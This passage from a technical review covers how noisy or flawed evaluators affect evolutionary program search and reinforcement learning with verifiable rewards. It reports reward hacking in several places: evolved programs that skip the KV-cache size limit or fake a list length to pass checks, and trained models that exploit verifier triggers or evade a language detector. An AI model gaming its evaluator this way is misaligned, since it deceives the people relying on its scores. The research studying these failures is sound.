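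Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured the damage on four simulated tasks, using a robot arm (Arm) and robots with six legs (Hexapod), two legs (Walker) and four legs (Ant). On Arm and Hexapod, they added random errors to the measurements. On Walker and Ant, the robot started each trial in a slightly different position. After each search, they re-scored every archived solution 512 times and rebuilt the archive from the medians. The corrected archives from MAP-Elites were worse than those from methods designed for uncertain scores. On Walker, they were even worse than archives filled with randomly generated solutions, because many of the earlier successes that MAP-Elites built on were due to luck.

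The obvious remedy, testing each new solution several times and admitting it on its average score, made scores more accurate but often didn't produce better archives. With the smallest budget, 256 evaluations per generation, repeated testing did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. On Hexapod and Ant it did about as well as MAP-Elites, and its archives contained fewer kinds of behaviour.

Flageat and Cully suggest that strict testing rejects useful stepping stones. An early controller might walk well once and fall over in most other trials, yet its offspring could become reliable walkers. A simpler possible cause is that repeated testing leaves fewer evaluations for new solutions. With a budget of 1,024 evaluations per generation and 32 tests per solution, an algorithm can try only 32 new solutions instead of 1,024. The experiments don't separate the two explanations, but under either one, stricter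 testing improved selection and reduced exploration.

Admitting solutions first and re-scoring them later worked better. Flageat, Huber and colleagues introduced Extract-ME, which uses a quarter of its evaluations to re-score solutions already in the archive. If ordinary MAP-Elites would try 128 new solutions in a generation, Extract-ME tries 96 and uses the other 32 evaluations for re-scoring. The table summarises their comparison on the same four tasks, with 1,024 evaluations per generation and ten runs of each method.

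| Method | How it deals with luck | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | Scores each solution once | Among the worst on every task |
| Strict entry testing | Averages 32 scores before admission | Good when behaviour measurements were noisy, but explored poorly on Ant |
| Deep-Grid | Lets newcomers replace higher scorers | Strong in several settings, weak on Ant |
| Archive-sampling | Re-scores the whole archive every generation | Among the best on Arm and Walker, but exceeded the budget on Hexapod and Ant |
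| Extract-ME | Re-scores part of the archive every generation | Matched the best method elsewhere and beat all others on Ant |

Re-scoring can still use too much of the evaluation budget. One adaptive method re-scored solutions whenever new ones competed with them. It did well on Arm, the simplest task, but poorly on the others because it had too few evaluations left for new solutions.

Re-scoring helps here, though it was ruinous on LeadingOnes, largely because the algorithms use the new scores differently. The (1+1) algorithm replaces the old score with a single new one, so one unlucky draw can permanently displace a good parent. Extract-ME combines each new score with all the earlier ones for that solution. It also keeps up to eight solutions per cell, so one that loses the top position can regain it. The goals differ too. A LeadingOnes run ends when the algorithm finds the best string,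 whereas an archive is the final product, so a false score in any cell makes the result worse.

### When offspring inherit the error

ShinkaEvolve and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve use language models to mutate programs. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, uses scores. OpenEvolve favours high-scoring programs and recent ones as parents. It shows the language model the parent's full code and three to five other programs from the archive, chosen for their high scores or their novelty. It also divides its programs among several "islands" that evolve separately, and periodically copies some programs to a neighbouring island.

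An over-scored program can spread by becoming a parent, appearing as an example when the model edits another parent, or moving to another island. If the scoring error is random, most of the program's offspring lose the advantage when they get their own scores. But if a fault in the program's code causes the high score, offspring that inherit the fault will also score too well.

Suppose a search holds 16 programs, keeps the top eight and gives each two offspring. One program contains a fault that the evaluator rewards with the highest score, and its offspring inherit it. The number of faulty programs doubles each generation, so after four generations all 16 have the fault and the search has no other programs to edit. A program with a lucky random score would also get two offspring in the first generation, but they would have no advantage in the next.

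Poudel and colleagues found two such faults. Their programs shrink a language model's KV cache, the stored data that the model uses to avoid reprocessing a long prompt, by choosing which entries to keep. The evaluator measured how well the model then answered questions on RULER, a benchmark for long prompts. In the search runs, each program was supposed to discard 83% of the cache.

In two of four runs, the winning program scored 95.6, the same as with no compression. Both programs had lost a short piece of code that cut the list of entries to the permitted length, so they kept the entire cache. The evaluator never checked how many entries a program kept. Poudel and colleagues restored the missing code and retested both programs on the full benchmark with 88% compression. The programs then scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the best program from a search the researchers had guided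 more closely.

In a longer run, the same fault caused the search to lose a working program. After 1,073 rounds, the best program scored 90.7, within about half a point of the guided search's program at 83% compression. By round 1,264, a program that kept the whole cache ranked first with 95.6, and the search did not retain the earlier one. The faulty program came from a different line of descent, so the false score had not damaged the working program's code. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often such losses happen.

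The inflated score on LeadingOnes was harmless because a mutation could produce a string whose true score was that high. Here, a program that really discards 83% of the cache has little chance of matching the score of one that discards nothing, so the false score stays in first place until someone fixes the evaluator. Poudel and colleagues added a check on the number of entries and made the evaluator treat violations as invalid output instead of scoring them.

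OpenEvolve neither enforced the markers that made the affected code off-limits nor explained them to the language model. Programs can also mislead an evaluator whose code is protected. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) follows 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but one program misled the evaluator by defining a new kind of list that reported the wrong length.

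Bäuerle and colleagues say these experiments frequently failed through reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without doing the intended task, but they don't give a rate. One user said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". An automated critic checked for known loopholes before each experiment, but new ones still appeared during the search. The mathematicians typically ran a short experiment, inspected the results, tightened the evaluator and started again. Several of them published papers based on what they found, so searches with exploitable evaluators could still be useful when an expert checked the results.

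Some high scores in these experiments didn't come from loopholes. One mathematician couldn't tell whether a good result was a lucky configuration or a new strategy. The difference also affects the search, because further mutations can build on a strategy but may gain nothing from a lucky configuration.

An imperfect score can still lead to a better design. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The search started from an existing design and tried to minimise a weighted combination of false positives and false negatives. The weights differed somewhat from those in the final evaluation because the search ran early in the project. The search still found a probe that, with an estimated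 probability above 95%, outperformed the baseline designs on separate test prompts.

Chance also affects these scores, because a probe design's performance depends on its random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained many copies of their probes and found that those that did best in validation also tended to do better in the final test. A trained probe keeps its weights, so it keeps the advantage of a lucky start. But an evolutionary search passes on the design, which would lose that advantage when retrained from different starting weights.

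### Evolution with a language model as the judge

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language-model judge could guide evolution on tasks where no program can score the results. Its system, MADE, breaks a request into specific yes-or-no requirements. One model then writes four solutions, and a stronger model judges which requirements each one meets and suggests changes. For three rounds, the system carries the best solution forward unchanged and creates revisions of the top half.

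On DevAI, a set of 55 software projects, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% for the best initial solutions to 61.9% after evolution, but the share of projects that met every requirement fell from 3.6% (two projects) to 1.8% (one project). An accurate judge would have given a complete solution the top score, so the system would have kept it. A difference of one project is too small to tell whether the judge preferred a worse program or the result varied between runs.

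On two other benchmarks, the judge that guided the evolution also graded the results. Average scores rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 on a set of reasoning and writing tasks, and from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100 on chart drawing. The work may have improved, become better suited to the judge's preferences, or both. Zhao and colleagues found that the judge's scores stayed consistent even when they added noise to the chart images, but this doesn't rule out bias, because a judge could overrate the same flaw every time.

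Written feedback seemed to help, as the final chart score was 59.9 with it and 54.3 when the generator received only a number. But the same judge wrote the feedback and gave the score, so following its advice would tend to raise the score whether or not the charts improved. To find out how much the feedback helps, researchers need an independent measure of the results and a comparison that gives the generator equally plausible but uninformative feedback.

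### A placebo for feedback

Liang, Gan and colleagues made both comparisons in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026). They asked two small Qwen models to write tests for programming-contest problems. A good test uses a valid input and exposes incorrect programs. For each input, the evaluator ran one program that the contest had accepted and treated its output as correct.

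This evaluator scores invalid inputs too generously. Suppose a problem specifies that a number is at least 1, but a test uses 0. The accepted program may return something arbitrary, and many other programs will return something else. The evaluator then counts these differences as faults exposed by the test, although the problem never required programs to handle 0.

Liang and colleagues compared three ways of producing tests. The one-shot method prompts the model once for up to three tests. The evolved method adds six mutated inputs to these, for up to nine candidates. The resampling method also produces up to nine, by prompting the model three separate times. For each method, the evaluator kept at most three tests, chosen by how many faulty programs they exposed. The researchers then measured the chosen tests on a separate group of faulty programs.

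They then froze the chosen tests and audited them by running them on other accepted programs. They removed a test, without replacing it, if any of these programs failed it or if their outputs differed. The table gives the differences in the percentage of faulty programs exposed.

| Problems and model | Evolved minus one-shot, before audit | Evolved minus one-shot, after audit | Evolved minus resampling, after audit |
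|---|---|---|---|
| 142 development problems, Qwen2.5 | 10.6 | 0.0 | −18.8 |
| 142 development problems, Qwen3.5 | 13.4 | −1.5 | −9.7 |
| 114 other problems, Qwen2.5 | 11.6 | 2.1 | −10.9 |
| 114 other problems, Qwen3.5 | 12.6 | 2.2 | −6.0 |

Nearly all of the apparent progress disappeared, and independent resampling did better in every case with the same number of candidates. The mutations followed fixed rules that did not depend on scores, so the evaluator's leniency could only affect selection. The reported gains were 9 to 15 points too high but, as in Hu and Tang's loops, that doesn't show how much true value the system lost. It probably lost some, since an invalid test could take one of the three places from a valid one.

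Accepted programs can disagree even when a test is valid, so two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the rejected inputs without knowing which method had produced them. Both agreed that 94.4% were invalid and 3.6% were valid, with the sample weighted to represent all the rejected inputs. The audit therefore rejected some valid inputs, but far too few to explain the lost gains.

To study exploration, Liang and colleagues ran a three-round loop in which the model saw its earlier inputs and the faulty programs each had exposed. A placebo version used the same prompts, the same number of rounds and similar counts of exposed programs, but shuffled which input had exposed which programs. If the model learned from these pairings, real feedback should have beaten the placebo. The "no feedback" comparison is independent resampling. All figures are percentage points after the audit.

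| Problems and model | Placebo minus no feedback | Real minus placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 114 problems, Qwen2.5 | −6.2 | 0.1 (−1.6 to 1.8) |
| 114 problems, Qwen3.5 | 3.2 | −0.5 (−2.1 to 1.1) |
| 138 further problems, Qwen2.5 | −11.4 | 2.0 (0.1 to 3.9) |
| 138 further problems, Qwen3.5 | 4.5 | 0.3 (−1.4 to 2.0) |

The older model did worse with feedback and the newer one did better, but placebo feedback had nearly the same effects. Most of the change therefore came from the multi-round format or from the general sense of progress that both kinds of feedback gave. The older model often failed to follow the longer prompts, so it produced fewer usable tests.

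The one positive difference between real and placebo feedback, 2.0 points, is not robust. It changed to −0.3 when Liang and colleagues compared equal numbers of usable candidates, a comparison they added after seeing the results. They also designed the placebo after running the first real-feedback experiment, and they relaxed the entry requirements for the 138 further problems because too few qualified. They consider the value of detailed feedback unresolved rather than zero.

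The feedback identified faulty programs only by arbitrary labels, so the model could learn which programs' faults were still unexposed but not what those faults were. The feedback also came from the lenient evaluator, which counted some invalid inputs as exposing faults. Accurate feedback that explained each fault might have beaten the placebo by more.

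## What goes wrong when the generator is retrained on a faulty score?

The generator in Liang and colleagues' loop received feedback in its prompt, but its weights never changed, so a wrong score stopped affecting its answers once the score left the prompt. Retraining on a wrong score changes the weights, so the error can affect every later answer. The usual retraining method for mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

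### Learning from a group of answers

Many RLVR systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. One update has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
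4. The algorithm changes the weights so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages become less likely.

If two of ten answers are right and the verifier makes no mistakes, the average reward is 0.2. Before the division, the advantage is 0.8 for each right answer and −0.2 for each wrong one. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. Training commonly adds clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model's probabilities, and a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

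A verifier with random errors gives bad answers an average reward equal to its false positive rate (FPR) and good answers an average reward equal to its true positive rate (TPR), which is FPR + J. When the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, it removes the FPR common to all answers and leaves J, the gap between the average rewards of good and bad answers.

The lenient judge from the filtering examples, with a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.75, has a J of 0.21. If 20% of answers are good, it scores good answers 0.168 above the average and bad ones 0.042 below it, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for a perfect judge. Training on its scores still pushes the generator toward good answers, but about a fifth as strongly. Used as a filter, it raised the share of good answers only from 20% to 24%. In training, the small scoring advantage for good answers applies at every update, so the effects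 can add up.

These figures are averages over many groups. In a single group with two good answers and eight bad ones, the judge typically passes both good answers and six of the bad ones, and the update reinforces all eight that passed. If the errors are random, the update reinforces different bad answers each time, and the mistakes largely cancel.

### Slower learning or a different outcome?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors change only the speed of learning or also where it ends. They treated each question as a bandit problem whose arms are different ways of answering, and derived an equation for *p*, the share of bad answers. In its simplest form it is:

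rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, or zero at the extremes, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- If J is above 0, bad answers become rarer and eventually almost disappear.
- If J is 0, there is no systematic change.
- If J is below 0, bad answers take over.

As long as J is positive, a noisier verifier only slows learning. According to the equation, the lenient judge would need about 3.6 times as many updates as a perfect verifier to reduce the share of bad answers from 80% to 20%.

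A KL penalty changes this conclusion because training then settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull toward the original model. A lower J weakens that push, so training longer does not recover all of the accuracy lost to noise.

The equation also shows that learning is slow when nearly all answers are bad and stops when *p* is 1. If the model never answers a question correctly, the verifier has nothing to reward. Even a perfect verifier can't help, because this kind of training only changes how often the model uses its existing ways of answering.

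Rad and colleagues tested these ideas by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They ran each program's tests, then randomly reversed some of the verdicts. The table gives the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved on its first attempt after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
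|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, and even a slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Training ended while the noisy runs were still behind the clean one, so the results don't show that they would eventually have caught up.

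The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link the gap to their formula for the last stages of training, but under that formula learning is faster when there are no false negatives, which would favour the lenient verifier. The early stages explain the gap better. When 87% of programs are wrong, the lenient verifier passes most programs but still fails many, so its rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.44. The strict verifier fails nearly everything, so its standard deviation is only about 0.19. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so at the same J, training pushes the model less than half as hard with the lenient verifier. The difference in accuracy was only 1.4 points in one pair of settings, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

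### Delay, plateau and collapse

All of this assumes random errors. Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they always knew the right answer. They started with an accurate verifier, added one type of error at a time, and trained two small models for 500 steps with four answers per question. The table shows first-attempt accuracy on new sums.

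| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
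| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using the format and then learned normally. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first was almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language. Both models then improved at the sums.

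When a verifier rejects a correct answer (a false negative), the model can still learn to give correct answers in another form that earns a reward. But if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole category of questions, the model gets no signal on those questions.

Random errors also caused delay, except that OLMo finished 13.5 points below its clean result when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. More training might have closed the gap, but the run ended too early to tell.

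Systematic false positives did much more harm. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every answer passed by about step 50. The groups no longer contained any differences to learn from, and accuracy plateaued well below the clean result. More training with the same verifier can't be relied on to end the plateau, although occasional verdicts from an oracle can restart progress.

Rewarding "Certainly" also led to a plateau, but rewarding "python" made accuracy collapse. Each reward changed how the models answered, beyond adding the rewarded word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened chattily and then worked through the sum, usually correctly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a program and then made up its output, since they had no way to run code.

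The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Why J misses the collapse

These verifiers accepted every correct answer, so their TPR was always 1 and their J could never fall below zero. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, learning should at worst have stopped. Yet both models were far less accurate after training with the "python" verifier than before.

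Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, but also accepts any answer that contains a certain word. The word appears in 10% of the model's answers, and only 5% of those are right, compared with 22% of the others. Overall accuracy is about 20%. The verifier accepts about 12% of wrong answers, so J is 0.88, which looks excellent. But answers with the word always pass and the others pass only 22% of the time, so training makes the word more common. If it spreads to every answer and nothing else changes, accuracy falls to 5%. If 40% of answers with the word had been right, accuracy would have risen to 40% and stopped there.

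With random errors, the undeserved rewards are spread over all kinds of wrong answers. Here they all go to one way of answering, and the final accuracy depends on how good that way of answering is. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger:

*C* = average of (true reward − group average) / group standard deviation, over answers with the trigger

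"True reward" means the reward a perfect verifier would give. *C* is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group and negative if they tend to be worse.

To test the idea, they trained OLMo 51 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase that appeared in 5 to 15% of its original answers. The outcome depended on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how common it was at the start, as four of the runs show.

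| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase when adding |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without it |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt without answering |

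The two phrases with a negative conditional advantage have almost the same value of *C*, but one was harmless and the other, which was twice as common at the start, was ruinous. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a rare phrase linked to wrong answers fades as the model learns to answer correctly, while a common one spreads before the model has learned enough. Phrases linked to right answers spread even if they are rare, because they become more frequent as the model improves.

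An audit before training can therefore be badly misleading. Rewarding "let me verify" and rewarding "add the first" would have produced similar error rates at the start, but the final accuracies were 17 points apart. A verifier with fewer initial errors can even do more harm. In another experiment, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. The models were less accurate after training than with the full range, apparently because the one-sided reward trained them to guess consistently too high or too low.

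The damage from a flaw in the verifier depends on the generator and on how reliably the flaw works. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that made the other models collapse had no effect on it. When the "python" rule worked only 80% of the time, learning was slow but the models no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they did not exploit it. A model that can solve most of the sums gets more reward by answering correctly than by using a trigger that works half the time.

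Real judges have produced failures similar to those caused by artificially injected keywords. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the judge tended to approve stock openings and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study, training against a pass/fail judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge passed.

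Other false positives never become exploitable. In a study of programming problems with incomplete tests, wrong programs that passed raised the training reward by about 8 points, but held-out accuracy barely changed and the false passes did not become more common over 800 steps. The model apparently found no general way to write wrong programs that would pass the tests.

### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

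The results of two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed some of the test results. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys.

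| | Plesner and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Reverses every verdict in a group | Replaces the key with one of the model's own wrong answers |
| When the question comes up again | Drawn afresh | The same error |
| Loss at 10% error | Under 1 point | 1.5 points |
| Loss at 50% error | 30 points (best score) | About 3 to 7 points |
| Loss at 100% error | Not tested | 8.5 to 10 points |

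The two papers nearly agree at low error rates. Plesner and colleagues found losses of under 1 point for error rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%. They used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, so the true losses could be somewhat larger. At a 20% error rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

At a 50% error rate, reversed verdicts, the supposedly tolerable error, do more harm than wrong answer keys. Reversing half of all verdicts reduces J to zero, so the tests no longer distinguish good programs from bad. Wrong keys on half the questions still leave accurate verdicts on the other half. The loss of 8.5 to 10 points, which gives the second paper its title, comes from training with no correct keys at all.

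Reversing every verdict in a group does so little harm below an error rate of 40% because it turns each advantage into its exact opposite. If this happens to a share *q* of groups, the average update is 1 − 2*q* times the clean one, or 0.4 times at an error rate of 30%. The update still points in the right direction on average, and fresh errors on each visit to a question prevent any one mistake from building up. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups cut the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing verdicts on individual answers at random cut it to 0.864. Individual reversals can distort each comparison within a group differently, and dividing by the standard deviation then no longer preserves the clean pattern.

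A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, and in Zhu and Kang's experiment that answer was one the model already tended to give. Average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with clean data, because the model could easily reproduce its own errors. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. Five algorithms designed to make training more stable or robust to noise didn't help much, including one given the true error rates.

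J also predicts this result poorly. When every key is wrong, correct answers never pass and some wrong ones do, so J is negative and accuracy should fall toward zero. Instead, the model did slightly better on first attempts than it had before training. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so it had probably learned to present answers in the expected form. Training with randomly chosen keys left accuracy 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's.

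Real annotation errors can also reduce a trained model's accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on the originals.

Differences between models and training set-ups account for much of the remaining disagreement. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of its rewards reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is still 0.4 and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts only slower learning. Another study, with a fixed amount of training, a KL penalty and no clipping, found that random errors caused losses of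 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Llama's collapse contradicts the claim that random errors only slow learning. The losses in the second study don't, because the claim applies to unlimited training without a KL penalty.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges, which is closer to what developers do when they have no reliable tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator's best score was 0.871, not far below the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. These are single runs, and the judges differed in more than one way, so the cause of the difference in results is uncertain.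 Still, the title's claim holds for only one of the two judges.

### Rewards with no information

Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so training on them should not improve a model. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

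Researchers have proposed three explanations. Clipping may amplify a tendency Qwen already had, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Qwen may have been trained on the test problems, since it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Or strong models may benefit from any such training, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved. The dispute is unresolved, but it is a good reason to distrust evidence of noise tolerance that comes only from Qwen models on old benchmarks.

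Earlier researchers made a related claim that has held up less well, that training on entirely wrong answer keys came within 5 points of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked those keys and found that at least 16.4% of them were right. The original check had missed alternative correct answers and different ways of writing the same answer. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct keys, the gap grew to 9 points.

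### Loss of variety

Even perfectly accurate rewards can narrow the range of answers a generator produces. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, training reduces the total share of bad answers, but it also changes how the correct answers are divided among different methods. A method's share of the correct answers grows only if it is larger than the sum of the squares of all the methods' shares. If three methods have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%, so only the first method's share grows. Eventually the most common method displaces the other correct ones.

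Researchers measure the loss with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *s* on each attempt,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average first-attempt accuracy rises from 26% to 45%. But the chance of solving the second problem within 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%.

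A model can lose its rare correct answers during training because they seldom appear in the training samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) shows that if a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time. Even at 10%, the group contains none 43% of the time. A group in which every answer fails gives GRPO no learning signal, so it doesn't directly reinforce the wrong answers. But updates from other problems keep changing the shared weights, and the rare correct answer may disappear before training reinforces it.

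Zhou tested this account by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, while training normally on the rest. Across three runs, this improved both first-attempt accuracy and the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts.

A lenient judge would add noise to groups of eight wrong answers. With an FPR of 0.75, it would pass some answers and fail others in about 90% of these groups. Training would then favour some wrong answers over others at random, whereas with an accurate verifier these groups would have no effect. These random mistakes cancel on average, but they could still make the generator stop producing a correct answer that was rare to begin with.

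Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct answer keys for 20 passes through the training set, then measured the narrowing (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026).

| Benchmark | First attempt, before | First attempt, after GRPO | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 96.2% | 93.0% |
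| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

The AIME figures come from only 30 problems, so that drop amounts to two of them. The loss was larger on OlympiadBench, a bigger set, where a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, reduced pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%.

Much of the damage came after first-attempt accuracy had almost stopped improving. Between epochs 5 and 20, average first-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so further updates on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can still make the model's answers more alike.

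Training also made some problems solvable that the original model had failed 256 times, but the totals fell because more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Their method penalises wrong answers even when the whole group fails, which ordinary GRPO can't do. These gains are consistent with the rule that training can't reinforce an answer with zero probability, because a model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a small chance of solving it, and skills learned on one problem can help with another.

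Narrowing is therefore common but not inevitable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary RLVR sometimes lowered pass@256, while a curriculum that took account of what the model could already solve raised it more consistently. Stopping early also helps. For one method Chen and colleagues tested, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4%, close to the original 78.5%. Zhu and Kang trained for only three epochs, which may be why training on clean data let their model solve more problems at every number of attempts they tested.

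Their model trained on wrong keys beat the original only on the first attempt and fell behind by as much as 6.1 points with more attempts. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversing 40% of verdicts at random lowered the share of programs that were right on the first attempt from 81% to 76%, but the share of problems solved within 16 attempts stayed at 89%.

The difference between plateau and collapse is even greater when a model gets several attempts. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen model rewarded for "Certainly" was 21 points less accurate than the cleanly trained model on the first attempt. Given 16 attempts, it solved 90% of the sums and the clean model solved 91%, so a good filter could still have found most of the right answers. The model rewarded for "python" solved 4% in 16 attempts.

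## Does the same evaluator do more damage as a filter or as a training signal?

Egashira and colleagues used their "Certainly" and "python" verifiers only for training, but their measurements let us estimate how the same verifiers would have performed as filters. Suppose the Qwen model trained with an accurate verifier writes up to 16 answers to each sum, and the system returns the first one that a faulty verifier accepts. Both faulty verifiers accept every right answer, so the system would be right at least 85.6% of the time, the model's first-attempt accuracy, and at most 91%, the share of sums it solves within 16 attempts. The table compares this with training the model with the faulty verifier and using a perfect filter to pick from 16 answers.

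| Flaw in the verifier | Faulty filter, accurate training | Faulty training, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 86 to 91% | 90% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 86 to 91% | 4% |

Neither flaw does much harm in a filter, but the "python" flaw does severe harm in training, even when a perfect filter follows. The estimate somewhat favours the faulty filter because it is applied to answers from a model that is already good at the task.

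### One reward model, two uses

For tasks with no answer key or test suite, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, learns from these comparisons to give preferred answers higher scores. Reinforcement learning then changes the generator's weights so that its answers score higher.

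The same reward model can also work as a filter. In best-of-n sampling, the generator produces *n* answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. The generator's weights stay the same.

Researchers often measure how far either method has moved a system from the original generator by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

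The average covers the new system's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a system always gives an answer that the original generator gave one time in eight, the KL divergence is log 8, or 2.1 nats.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on *n*. An answer that outscores a fraction *u* of the generator's answers becomes *n*·*u*^(*n*−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

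KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Picking the best of four answers therefore moves the system 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats. With 1,000 answers the figure is 5.9 nats, and with 60,000 it is 10.

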